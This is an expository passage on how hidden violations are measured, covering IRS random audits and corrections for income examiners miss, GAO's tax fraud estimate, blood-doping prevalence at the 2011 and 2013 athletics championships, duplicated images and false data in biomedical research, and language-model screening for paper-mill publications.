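These percentages are shares of income, not of people. GAO analysed the audits of sole proprietors for 2014 and 2015, counting only what auditors found. About 65% had underreported their business income, by an average of $13,500, while 28% had reported it correctly and 7.5% had reported too much.

The audits also show that reported income is a poor guide to who evades. About 37% of the 1.9 million taxpayers who reported a loss or no income moved into a higher income bracket after an audit, so a table of evasion by reported income would count some well-off evaders as poor.

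### Separating error from evasion

An audit can show that a return is wrong without showing why. GAO reports that the IRS lacks the data to distinguish deliberate evasion from mistakes, many of which result from complicated tax law. Sole proprietors have more opportunities to make mistakes than employees, who can copy their wages from a form.

People who reported too much income provide a rough guide to how common honest mistakes are, since almost nobody overpays on purpose. If honest mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower reported income, about 7.5% of sole proprietors would have reported too little by mistake, far fewer than the 65% who reported too little. But honest mistakes probably lower reported income more often, because forgetting a cash payment is easier than inventing one and people may look harder for mistakes that cost them money. The comparison therefore suggests that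 much of the underreporting is deliberate, but it can't give a percentage.

GAO used a different method, simulation, for its 2026 estimate that fraud costs $116–304 billion a year. The simulations combined IRS fraud cases, possible fraud within the tax gap, and evasion in the shadow economy. The wide range reflects how little is known about intent, even after decades of random audits.

### The Danish experiment

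The difference between wages and business income in the US might reflect who earns each kind. For example, people who dislike paying tax may prefer to work for themselves. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment, run with the Danish tax agency, that examined whether people who don't evade tax are honest or lack the opportunity. The experiment used a stratified random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The agency thoroughly audited about half of them after they had filed their returns for 2006, and deliberately did not audit the other half.

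Taxpayers hid about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported to the agency, and roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer could report. Since third parties reported about 95% of all income, taxpayers hid about 2% overall. Having income that nobody else reported also predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as age and sex did. This suggests that Danes evade little mainly because they have few chances to do so.

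The following year, before the filing deadline, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen employees. It told some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a one in two chance of an audit. A comparison group received no letter. The warnings led people to declare more self-reported income, and the effect was larger among those told that an audit was certain. Neither warning changed the income that third parties reported. People the agency had audited the year before also declared more self-reported income.

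These responses are evidence that some of the underreporting was deliberate, because people would otherwise have had little reason to respond to the odds of an audit. But the increase doesn't measure evasion exactly. A letter might also make honest people check their figures more carefully, and some evaders may have ignored the warning or hidden income that they didn't expect an auditor to find.

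The letters also show why random audits should cover returns already filed. If taxpayers learn before filing that they are in the sample, they may report more honestly than everyone else, and the estimate of evasion will be too low.

### Catching evaders or measuring evasion

Random audits recover less money than targeted ones. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford University, the IRS and elsewhere replayed old audits to measure the trade-off between recovering money and estimating underpayment accurately. They treated the NRP's random audits for 2006–2014 as the whole population, so they knew the true average underpayment. In each simulated year, they used a selection strategy to choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, then estimated the average underpayment across the full set.

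| How the strategy chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Lottery that favours risky returns | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

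The bias is the average error over 20 runs, and the spread is how much the estimates varied between runs, both as percentages of the true average. In theory the random sample has no bias, so its 1.5% comes from chance.

The researchers designed the lottery both to raise revenue and to estimate underpayment. A computer model predicts the underpayment on each return and sorts the returns into groups by risk. The lottery then picks a group, favoring riskier groups, and selects a return at random from it. Because the researchers know every return's chance of selection, they can weight the results to match, so a return with a 1 in 200 chance counts 200 times. This makes the estimate right on average, but a single large underpayment on a low-risk return can change it a lot. Guaranteeing each group a minimum chance of selection reduces this problem but raises somewhat less revenue.

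The second and third strategies chose too few returns at random to base an estimate on those alone, so the researchers used a computer model to estimate the underpayment on every return. The third strategy had the smallest typical error (the square root of the sum of squared bias and squared spread), at about 10%, compared with about 15% for the random sample and 25% for the lottery. The researchers still consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes if they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased.

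The simulation could measure the bias only because a full set of random audits supplied the true figure. An agency that stopped random audits would not know how large its bias was or whether it was growing. Every strategy in the simulation also started with two years of purely random audits, so even the most targeted strategy learned from random data.

The IRS now selects returns for these audits in two samples. It tested this design on returns for 2019, selecting 4,000 with it and another 4,000 the old way. Machine-learning models score each return for the risk and likely size of an underpayment. For the first sample, the IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely audited kinds of violation, then draws 1,500 at random from the groups. Every return has some chance of selection, so the results can represent the whole population. The second sample, of 2,500 returns,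 concentrates on those for which the models predict a large change in tax.

The first sample matters most for estimating the tax gap, and it is small. All else being equal, 1,500 returns give a margin of error about three times as wide as the 14,200 audited for 2015. Estimates for particular groups also suffer. The old samples included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and the new ones include fewer than 500. The IRS is looking for ways to fill such gaps with data from ordinary audits, but those audits select returns on suspicion, which would bias the estimates unless the agency's statistical corrections work well.

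GAO found that the IRS had abandoned the old method after 2019 without first evaluating the new one. The IRS had not set targets for judging whether the new samples worked, and some of the technical documentation was still in draft.

### The delayed update

In October 2023 the IRS (2023) began updating its tax gap estimates every year, and a second update followed in October 2024. The next, due in the fall of 2025, was to cover 2023 and revise the figures for earlier years, but the IRS has not published it. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration had held it up. Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, has questioned the usefulness of the estimates and wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable". The update still had no release date on 17 November 2026, according to the economist Paul Krugman, cited in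 EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

The latest official figure is therefore still the projection for 2022, and its assumptions about individuals come from audits of returns for 2016 and earlier. Johnson argues that the missing update, for 2023, would have provided a baseline for measuring the effect of the later staff cuts at the IRS under President Trump. It might also have used the audits of 2019 returns, which IRS officials had expected to be ready in late 2024 or soon after. Without newer audit results for the years before the cuts, researchers who later find a rise in evasion will struggle to tell whether it began before or after them.

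## Estimating what tax auditors miss

Auditing a random sample of taxpayers shows how much unreported income examiners would find if they audited everyone, but examiners don't find all unreported income. Cash sales may leave no record, and a taxpayer with an undeclared bank account has no reason to mention it. The IRS uses a statistical model to estimate what examiners missed, which raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

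### The fixed multiplier

*Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (Risler, Fieman and colleagues, 2022) traces the correction back to the IRS's random audits for 1976. Examiners in those audits worked without the documents that employers, banks and others send to the IRS about people's income. When the IRS later compared the documents with the audit results, it found that examiners had missed $2.28 of documented but unreported income for every dollar they had found. They had therefore found about 30% of that income (1 ÷ 3.28).

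The documents served as ground truth for this kind of income, so the 30% directly measured the examiners' sensitivity. The IRS then extended it to income that no document covered, usually by multiplying what examiners found by 3.28. If they found $1,000 of undeclared cash sales, the IRS counted $3,280.

This assumes that examiners miss the same share of both kinds of income. They probably miss more of the undocumented income, because bank interest also appears on the taxpayer's own statements, while cash income may not be recorded anywhere. The IRS also could not update the figure, because examiners had the documents in all its later studies.

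### Two equations fitted together

In the late 1980s the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to estimate missed income from differences between examiners, and in 1991 published an application to income tax. Feinstein called it detection controlled estimation. It has one equation for the taxpayer and one for the examiner, which in simplified form are

income hidden = a + b × features of the return + chance variation

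share found = c + d × examiner's experience + examiner's own skill + chance variation

If the first equation gives a negative number, the model treats the taxpayer as hiding nothing. The second stays between 0 and 1. The IRS never observes either quantity, only their product:

amount found = income hidden × share found

A computer therefore has to fit both equations at once. It searches for the values of a, b, c, d and each examiner's skill that would have made the actual audit results most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. When an audit finds nothing, the model allows for two explanations:

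probability of finding nothing = probability that nothing was hidden + probability that something was hidden × probability that the examiner missed all of it

When an audit finds $600, the taxpayer may have hidden $600 and the examiner found everything, or the taxpayer may have hidden $1,200 and the examiner found half. The model adds up all such combinations. If f describes how probable each hidden amount is for that return, and h how probable each share found is for that examiner, then

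likelihood of finding amount A = ∫ h(s) × f(A ÷ s) × (1 ÷ s) ds

where s runs over every share the examiner might have found, up to 1. Multiplying the results for all the audits gives the likelihood of the whole set.

Feinstein's estimates from older random audits were close to what the IRS had assumed based on the 1976 study. This is mildly reassuring because the two methods use different evidence. But neither had evidence about income that no document recorded and no examiner found.

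Feinstein and the economist Brian Erard later extended the method for the IRS so that it could handle different kinds of income. Their version splits the taxpayer's equation into two, one for whether someone hid a given kind of income and one for how much they hid.

### What differences between examiners reveal

Suppose two examiners each audit 100 comparable returns, and every dishonest return hides $200. The first examiner finds the money on 50 returns and the second on 30, so they find averages of $100 and $60 a return. If e is the share of returns that hide income, and s₁ and s₂ are the two examiners' sensitivities, the likelihood of these results is proportional to

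(e × s₁)⁵⁰ × (1 − e × s₁)⁵⁰ × (e × s₂)³⁰ × (1 − e × s₂)⁷⁰

It is highest when e × s₁ is 50% and e × s₂ is 30%. Many combinations of the three unknowns satisfy both conditions, including these:

| Share of returns hiding income | First examiner's sensitivity | Second examiner's sensitivity | Income hidden per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 60% | $100 |
| 75% | 67% | 40% | $150 |
| 100% | 50% | 30% | $200 |

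The audit results fit all three rows equally well. They show that the second examiner finds 60% as much as the first, but not how much the first one misses. Detection controlled estimation uses the best examiner as the benchmark, which in effect assumes the top row. Here the two examiners found $16,000, and the model would estimate that the 200 returns hid $20,000, or 1.25 times as much. GAO describes the result as what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have detected. In the full model, the estimate also depends on the shape of f, which is itself an assumption about income nobody has seen.

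The method depends on the returns being comparable. If the second examiner's returns really had only $60 of hidden income each, both examiners found everything, and the model would wrongly add $40 of missed income to each of those returns. The IRS sends complicated returns to office-based examiners or to revenue agents who may visit the taxpayer's business, so assignment is not random. The model adjusts for what the IRS knows about each return, but it may still count any remaining difference in difficulty as a difference in skill.

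An examiner can also look more skilled than others by chance. If 20 examiners each audited 15 returns drawn at random from a pool in which half hid $200, and all of them found every hidden dollar, the luckiest would average about $148 a return instead of the expected $100. Anyone who used that examiner as the benchmark would conclude that the group misses about a third of hidden income, when it misses none. The likelihood function accounts for chance, but it does so well only with enough audits per examiner. The IRS usually requires an examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the relevant kind of income. GAO warns that fewer examiners will reach that number now that the IRS samples only about 4,000 returns a year.

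The model also assumes that examiners never report income that doesn't exist. If $20 of the first examiner's $100 came from mistakes against the taxpayer, the true figure would be $80, and the correction would extend the same mistakes to the second examiner's returns. GAO gives this as one reason the method could overestimate evasion.

### How the IRS uses the method

The IRS first used detection controlled estimation in its tax gap estimates for 2001 and condensed the results into four multipliers. The lowest was 2.009, for wages, interest and other easily checked income on non-business returns with income below $100,000. The highest was 4.158, for harder-to-check income on the same returns, such as rents. Examiners had therefore found about half of the unreported income that was easy to check and about a quarter of the unreported income that was harder to check, compared with the benchmark.

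Later estimates replaced the multipliers with a simulation. For each return and each kind of income, a model predicts the probability that the examiner missed something and the total amount the taxpayer hid. The IRS then draws a random number to decide whether the return receives any missed income. If each return in a group has a 5% chance of having $40,000 of missed income, about one in 20 receives the whole $40,000 and the others receive nothing. Adding the average, $2,000, to every return would produce the right total but would unrealistically show almost everyone hiding a little. The IRS repeats the draws ten times, calculates the extra tax each time and averages the results.

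The model cannot estimate underreported tips because too few people in the sample receive tips. The IRS instead assumes that people underreport tips at the rate examiners find for sole proprietors' income.

Risler and colleagues give the tax gap for individuals before and after the correction:

| Source of the underreported tax, 2014–2016 | Found by examiners ($ billion a year) | After the correction ($ billion a year) | Increase |
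|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietors' income, excluding farms | 34 | 80 | 2.4 times |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | 6 | 25 | about 4 times |
| Capital gains | 4 | 18 | 4–5 times |
| Rents and royalties | 6 | 21 | 3–4 times |
| All income, including kinds not listed | 70 | 191 | 2.7 times |
| Credits, deductions and other items | 75 | 87 | 1.2 times |
| Total | 145 | 278 | 1.9 times |

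The correction nearly doubles the total and almost triples the part due to unreported income. It hardly changes the rest, because taxpayers have to claim credits and deductions on the return, where examiners can see them.

The correction is largest for capital gains and for income from partnerships and S corporations, whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. Examiners probably also differ most in expertise on these kinds of income. If even the best examiners struggle with a complicated partnership, a fourfold increase may still be too small.

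### Criticism of the correction

GAO criticised the IRS in 2024 for not analysing why its examiners seemed to miss so much. Poor training, too little time and carefully hidden money would each need a different remedy. Part of the $133 billion estimate might also come from flaws in the model. The researchers who produced the estimates had not told the division that carries out the audits where its examiners appeared to be missing income, and officials in that division were unfamiliar with the method.

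IRS officials told GAO that it was unclear whether the method overestimates or underestimates evasion. Having a second examiner audit some of the same taxpayers would test this, but the officials said the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. GAO suggested checking whether missed income is related to examiners' experience or pay grade, and whether the pattern is stable over time. A stable pattern would make the model more credible, but it would not reveal income that no examiner detects.

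The IRS doesn't apply the correction consistently either. It assumes that examiners find all misreported income when it estimates improper payments of the Earned Income Tax Credit, but that they miss some when it estimates how much the credit adds to the tax gap.

The IRS agreed with GAO's criticism. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, the IRS reported in July 2025 that an outside group was helping to develop a replacement method, which it planned to use in a tax gap publication due in summer 2026. The IRS is still holding back its tax gap update, so no figure based on the new method has been published.

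### Evasion that every examiner misses

Suppose each return in the earlier example also leaves out $50 hidden in an offshore account that neither examiner can trace. The examiners still find averages of $100 and $60, so the model still estimates $100 a return, but the true average is now $150. Auditing more returns would narrow the margin of error around $100 but would not bring the estimate closer to $150. Adding the missing $50 to the total requires other evidence or an assumption.

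An IRS pilot gives some reason to think that this happens with the very rich. Two groups of examiners independently reviewed the same returns, all reporting more than $30 million of income, to decide which issues an audit should investigate. One group normally carries out the random audits, and the other specialises in wealthy taxpayers. GAO reports that, in the initial results, the specialists generally identified different issues from the usual examiners. If the usual examiners would have missed those issues in an audit, the estimates leave them out too. However, the pilot compared lists of possible issues, not amounts of unpaid tax.

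John Guyton, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues tested the same idea in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), using data from random audits, ordinary audits and the IRS's campaign against offshore evasion. Examiners had rarely noticed the hidden offshore accounts that some randomly audited taxpayers later disclosed. The researchers also found that random audits miss most evasion through partnerships and similar businesses, because examiners checking an owner's personal return seldom audit the business too.

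Their explanation is that sophisticated evasion has a fixed cost. Advisers and shell companies might cost $50,000 whether a taxpayer hides $10,000 or $10 million, so they are worth buying only for people with a lot to hide. High earners also face a higher risk of audit, which gives them more reason to pay for concealment. People who hide their money well therefore look more honest in audit data than they are.

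After correcting for this, Guyton and colleagues estimate that people in the bottom half of the income distribution fail to report 7% of their true income, while the top 1% fail to report more than 20%. About 6 percentage points of the top figure are sophisticated evasion that random audits miss. That estimate depends on assumptions about how much money people hide in these ways and who owns it, so it is less certain than the finding that examiners overlook such evasion. Examiners also missed most of the remaining unreported income, which was estimated using detection controlled estimation and is subject to that method's uncertainties.

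### The dispute over who holds the undetected income

Estimates of inequality also depend on who earns the unreported income. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the top 1% of Americans received roughly a fifth of pre-tax national income in the 2010s. Gerald Auten, then at the US Treasury, and David Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, estimated roughly 14%. The two teams disagree about several kinds of income missing from tax returns, and unreported business income is one of the most important.

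Piketty, Saez and Zucman distribute unreported business income in proportion to the business income that people do report. Auten and Splinter use patterns from the random audits, which give much more of it to people below the top 1%. A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose one business owner reports $1 million and nine others report $100,000 each, and that together they hide $570,000:

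| How the hidden income is shared out | Hidden by the top owner | Top owner's share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported income | $300,000 | 53% |
| Equally | $57,000 | 43% |

Neither team would divide the money equally, but the example shows that two researchers who agree on the total can still differ by ten percentage points on the top share.

Auten and Splinter object that the proportional rule conflicts with what examiners find. Many people who hide business income report small profits or losses, but the rule assigns them little or no hidden income and assigns the most to people who declared large profits. Piketty, Saez and Zucman reply that Auten and Splinter's results would require untaxed business income to be spread far more equally than taxed business income, which they find implausible. They also point out that rich owners have more ways to hide money from examiners,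 as Guyton and colleagues found.

The comparison also depends on how taxpayers are ranked. Someone who reports $60,000 and hides $400,000 ranks near the bottom by reported income and near the top by true income. Ranking by true income is the right way to measure inequality, and it makes evasion look more concentrated among the rich. But when the $400,000 comes from the IRS simulation, that taxpayer ranks near the top because of a random draw. An almost identical taxpayer to whom the draw assigned no hidden income stays near the bottom and appears honest. The simulation can therefore make evasion at the top look high partly because it moves its simulated evaders there.

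The audits are evidence against a strictly proportional rule, since examiners found that over a third of the taxpayers who reported a loss or no income belonged in a higher bracket. They are much weaker evidence about the very top of the income distribution, where a low rate of detected evasion could mean that people are honest or that they hide income well. Detection controlled estimation can't determine which, because it was designed to estimate a total and its estimates for the rich rely on the same examiners' findings.

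### GAO's estimate of tax fraud

Even a perfect correction for missed income would not separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes. In September 2026, GAO tried to isolate deliberate evasion, using data from 2018 to 2024 to estimate that fraud costs $116–304 billion a year. According to GAO's *Tax Fraud Costs Up to $304 Billion Each Year* (2026), the estimate covers both detected and undetected fraud and was the first of its kind.

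GAO combined three simulations, each with its own assumptions. The first is based on IRS cases and covers both proven fraud and possible fraud that the agency had detected. The second is based on the tax gap and includes undetected fraud. The third covers the shadow economy, which is legal work and trade that people deliberately hide from the government.

GAO used Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the result. Suppose fraud accounts for somewhere between 10% and 40% of a $400 billion gap. Thousands of random picks would then produce losses between $40 billion and $160 billion. More runs would not narrow that range, because it comes from the uncertainty about fraud's share. GAO also drew on academic research (Bell, 2026, *Tax fraud losses could be as much as $304 billion a year*).

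The estimate also includes fraud by identity thieves who claim other people's refunds and by paid preparers who falsify returns, sometimes without their clients' knowledge.

Official action covers only a small part of the estimated loss. In fiscal year 2024, the IRS opened more than 2,600 criminal investigations and issued 1,400 fraud-related penalties. The penalties totaled $115 million, about a thousandth of GAO's lower estimate. That ratio is not a detection rate, because a penalty differs from the tax lost and the IRS can recover unpaid tax without proving intent to evade it.

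## Traces in blood, papers and bank records, and retests of old samples

Some violations leave traces, such as unusual blood values, a photograph that appears twice, or a household that buys more food than its reported income would suggest. Researchers can study these traces without relying on honest survey answers or on auditors to find hidden money. Other evidence appears years later, when a laboratory retests a stored sample or somebody leaks a bank's client list. Researchers still have to work out how often innocent behaviour leaves the same trace and how many violations leave none.

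### Blood profiles at two world championships

Blood doping uses transfusions or drugs such as erythropoietin (EPO) to raise the number of red blood cells, which carry oxygen. It mainly helps endurance athletes. No direct test reliably detects a transfusion of an athlete's own blood, but blood doping can alter the blood's composition for weeks. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) used such changes to estimate how many athletes at the 2011 and 2013 World Championships, in Daegu and Moscow, had blood doped. Officials took blood from all the athletes at both events, 3,683 samples, so the results don't depend on who volunteered or whom testers suspected.

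The researchers gave each sample a score that combines seven measurements, including the concentration of haemoglobin and the share of young red cells. The scores of clean and doped athletes overlap, so a single score rarely settles whether someone has doped. The scores of a whole group are more informative. The researchers simulated a clean population and a population using small doses of EPO, taking account of factors such as sex, age and time spent at altitude. For each population they drew a curve showing the share of athletes at or below each score. If some of the real athletes have doped, their curve should be a mixture of the other two:

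observed curve = (1 − prevalence) × clean curve + prevalence × doped curve

The observed curve therefore lies part of the way from the clean curve to the doped one, and that fraction is the prevalence:

prevalence = area between clean and observed curves ÷ area between clean and doped curves

The area between two such curves equals the difference between the groups' average scores. If clean athletes averaged 0, doped athletes 1 and the real athletes 0.18, the prevalence would be 18%. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, this calculation takes the observed result, subtracts what an innocent population would produce, and divides by the difference that the violation makes.

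The study gives these estimates for endurance athletes, with 95% intervals:

| | Daegu, 2011 | Moscow, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All endurance athletes | 18% (14–22%) | 15% (12–19%) |
| Women | 22% (16–28%) | 12% (9–16%) |
| Men | 15% (9–20%) | 17% (12–22%) |

World Athletics had begun tracking athletes' blood values over time in 2011, and the researchers expected blood doping to fall as a result, but the changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. Estimates for some countries changed much more. In one unnamed country, the estimate fell from 74% of 27 athletes to 9% of 31. But estimates for small teams are very imprecise, and one country's interval for 2011 runs from 63% to an impossible 114%.

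All these figures depend on where the researchers placed the two reference curves. If doping moved athletes' scores only half as far as the simulated EPO doses did, an estimate of 18% would mean that 36% had doped. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer doping methods, including drugs that make the body produce more of its own EPO and drugs that help red cells mature. Their effects on the score may differ from EPO's.

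The clean curve is also hard to check, because there is no reference group of elite athletes known to be clean. The researchers' curve corresponds to athletes in non-endurance events, and any blood doping among them would make the estimates too low. Altitude training also changes blood values, but nobody had recorded it in Daegu, so the researchers assumed that half of the endurance athletes had recently spent time above 1,000 metres.

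Scores in Moscow were also 0.16 points lower than in Daegu for no biological reason, and the researchers corrected for this. Without that correction, the estimate in the example with averages one point apart would change by 16 percentage points, which is about the size of the estimate itself. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory analysed the 2013 samples. WADA suspended it in 2015, after an inquiry found that it had helped to cover up doping, so the 2013 figures are somewhat less trustworthy.

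Faiss and colleagues contrast their 18% estimate for blood doping with the survey estimate of about 44% for doping of all kinds in Daegu, but the two figures also cover different groups of athletes. The blood estimate applies to runners and walkers at distances of 800 metres or more, who gave 31% of the samples. If no other athletes had blood doped, the rate among all athletes in Daegu would be about 6%. The score can miss steroids and stimulants, which sprinters and throwers have more reason to use, and it cannot detect doping whose effects on the blood wore off months earlier. The blood results are therefore compatible with both disputed survey estimates for Daegu, 21.2% and 43.6%, but they make it very unlikely that the 0.5% of tested athletes who failed a drug test there were the only dopers.

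### Duplicated images in biomedical papers

Published papers can contain traces of fraud that anyone can look for. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) examined 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All the papers mentioned Western blots, images that show proteins as dark bands. Bik checked the figures by eye for images that appeared more than once in a paper but supposedly came from different experiments. A paper counted as having duplicated images only if both co-authors agreed with her.

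They found 782 such papers, or 3.8%, and sorted them by the most serious problem in each:

| Type of duplication | Papers | Share of all papers examined |
|---|---|---|
| The same image used twice | 230 | 1.1% |
| An image shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 | 1.7% |
| Parts of an image copied or altered | 196 | 1.0% |

A scientist who assembles a figure from dozens of similar files can easily insert one twice by mistake. Rotating an image or copying a single band takes more deliberate effort, so Bik and colleagues consider these types of duplication somewhat more likely to be misconduct, though they could not determine intent in any particular case. The same search gives a rate of 1.0%, 2.7% or 3.8%, depending on which types count as probable fraud.

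The definition of duplication matters even more. An earlier study found duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals, while Bik and colleagues found them in 6.8% of 427 papers from the same journals. The earlier study had also counted images reused to represent the same experiment, which does not falsify a result.

The true share of these papers with false data is probably higher than 3.8%. The search could not detect invented numbers, fabricated images that appeared only once, or images reused from other papers. Nobody knows what share of duplications Bik missed, because there was no independent list to compare with hers. Duplications also clustered by author. When the researchers took 559 of the problem papers and checked other papers by their first and last authors, 11.1% of those other papers also contained duplications. The rate per paper therefore can't be compared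 directly with the roughly 2% of scientists who admit to fabrication or falsification.

Rates also differ widely between journals and fields. The rate was 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects images before publication, and 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) found image problems in 40% of animal studies of one type of brain haemorrhage, and cites rates of 6.1% to more than 25% in several other collections of papers. Researchers may have chosen some of these collections because they already looked suspicious, so averaging the rates would not give a rate for biomedical research as a whole.

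### False data in clinical trials

A paper usually reports only averages and percentages, and it is hard to tell from these whether anyone measured the patients. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, therefore began asking authors for spreadsheets of each patient's data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020.

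Carlisle looked for repeated runs of numbers, impossible values, wrong calculations and material copied from other papers. Any of these could count as false data. Trials with flaws that would have justified retraction, in Carlisle's opinion, were "zombies":

| | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient spreadsheets | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient spreadsheets | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
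| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Carlisle didn't choose the trials at random, so the first two rows don't measure how much a spreadsheet improves detection. Until early 2019, the journal asked for data mainly when a trial looked suspicious. It then began asking for data from every trial submitted from seven countries that sent it many papers, including China, India, Egypt and Japan. But requesting data from suspicious trials cannot explain most of the gap, because 59 (43%) of the 137 spreadsheets received after the change contained false data, almost the same share as in the full set.

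Nationality explains less of the gap than it appears to. The country figures for the later period add up to 29 spreadsheets from outside the seven countries, 12 of which contained false data. Only one of those 29 trials was a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108 from the seven countries. The journal also asked for data from trials it had provisionally accepted, which may explain why the flaws in trials from other countries tended to be milder. The share of all submitted trials with false data could plausibly be anywhere from the 14% that Carlisle found to roughly 44%, the figure if false data were as common in trials without spreadsheets as in those with them.

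*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 trials from the later period. All 35 that the journal had judged bad enough to retract were among the 138 with patient data. These 35 had fewer authors and came from single hospitals or centres, but otherwise looked much like the other trials, so an editor could not have picked them out from the manuscripts. The study used the original investigation's verdicts, so it doesn't test whether other experts would have reached the same ones.

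Carlisle describes the classification as a matter of opinion. Carlisle knew where each trial came from and trusted authors less if they had submitted a zombie before. Carlisle also overlooked signs of fabrication, spending hours editing one trial without noticing that sequences of numbers repeated in its spreadsheet. The authors eventually explained that a medical student had made up the data. In other cases, a copying error or an incompetent calculation could have produced the false data without any intent to deceive.

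Carlisle had previously developed a test that needs only the published averages. In a properly randomised trial, chance alone should determine how much the groups differ in age, weight and other characteristics before treatment. The test combines these differences into one value between 0 and 1 for each trial, and the values from honest trials should be spread evenly over that range. Trials whose groups are far too similar or too different have values near 0 or 1. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated trials with values below 0.01, but 61 of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data had higher values, so the test does not replace checking the spreadsheets.

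*Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) applied the test to 568 trials that a medical database had added over 18 days in 2022. Combined p-values within 0.05 of 0 or 1 should have occurred in 10% of trials, but occurred in 26.2%. If every trial with a real problem gave an extreme value, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the share of problem trials at (0.262 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 18%.

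Much of that could be innocent. Some authors confuse the standard deviation, which describes how much patients differ, with the standard error, which describes how precise an average is. After allowing for this mistake, Klang and Olsson still found extreme values in 20.6% of trials, which lowers the corrected estimate to 12%. The test also assumes that the characteristics are unrelated, but heavier patients, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure. When the researchers assumed a very strong correlation of 0.8 between all characteristics, the share of trials with extreme values fell to 9.2%, and the excess disappeared. Correlations that strong are unlikely throughout a trial, but the estimate depends heavily on the correlations, which the published averages do not show. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* applied a similar idea to trials in spinal medicine and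 found no sign of widespread problems with randomisation.

Reviewers who screen trials for trustworthiness have also reported high failure rates. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites a screening in which 95 of 374 pregnancy and childbirth trials (25%) merited exclusion, and a guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome that excluded 45% of eligible trials. A trial can fail screening without containing fabricated data, so these rates measure how many trials reviewers would not rely on.

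### Paper mills

Paper mills are businesses that write fake papers and sell places on the author list. They reuse sentences and images to save time, which leaves traces across many papers. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise the wording of titles and abstracts from 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers. The model flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024.

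Scancar and colleagues measured the model's sensitivity and specificity on two sets of papers that it had not seen in training. Correcting the 9.87% with each pair gives different results:

| Validation set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share of mill papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | 86.6% | 95.6% | 6.7% |
| Papers suspected by image experts | 87.2% | 99.1% | 10.4% |

The published 95% interval of 9.83–9.90% covers only sampling error, which is small in such a large sample, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The larger uncertainty is how often the model wrongly flags ordinary honest papers. To avoid including undetected fakes, the researchers took their honest examples mostly from four leading journals, highly cited Taiwanese papers and papers from three Nordic countries. A competent but formulaic paper from a provincial hospital may look more like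 a mill's work than any of these. If the model wrongly flagged 9.87% of honest papers, it would produce the observed rate even if no mill papers existed.

The trend over time is evidence against that extreme case. The model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before the first reports of paper mills, and more than 15% from the early 2020s. Honest writing may also have changed, but probably not by enough to explain the increase.

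The results for individual countries are harder to interpret. The model flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Of the mill papers the model missed, 90% came from China, which Scancar and colleagues take as some evidence that it does not simply react to Chinese authors' English. But most of the mill papers in the test sets probably came from China too, so this result would be expected anyway. Interpreting the 36% requires knowing how often the model flags honest Chinese papers, and the training examples included only 101 papers from Chinese institutions that the researchers presumed honest. The researchers stress that a flag is a statistical signal, not a finding of misconduct. A genuine paper might have followed a popular template, or a mill might have copied its wording.

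Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, looked for links between papers instead. They used reports on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published research, to connect 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers. Papers with the same images tended to appear in the same years and with the same publishers, as they would if a paper mill had placed them in batches. Images shared between papers are stronger evidence of organised fraud than images duplicated within one paper, because unrelated research groups would not accidentally publish the same photograph. However, they don't show which of the named authors knew about the fraud.

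Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers, even though readers had already exposed them. The share is probably smaller among mill papers that nobody has noticed.

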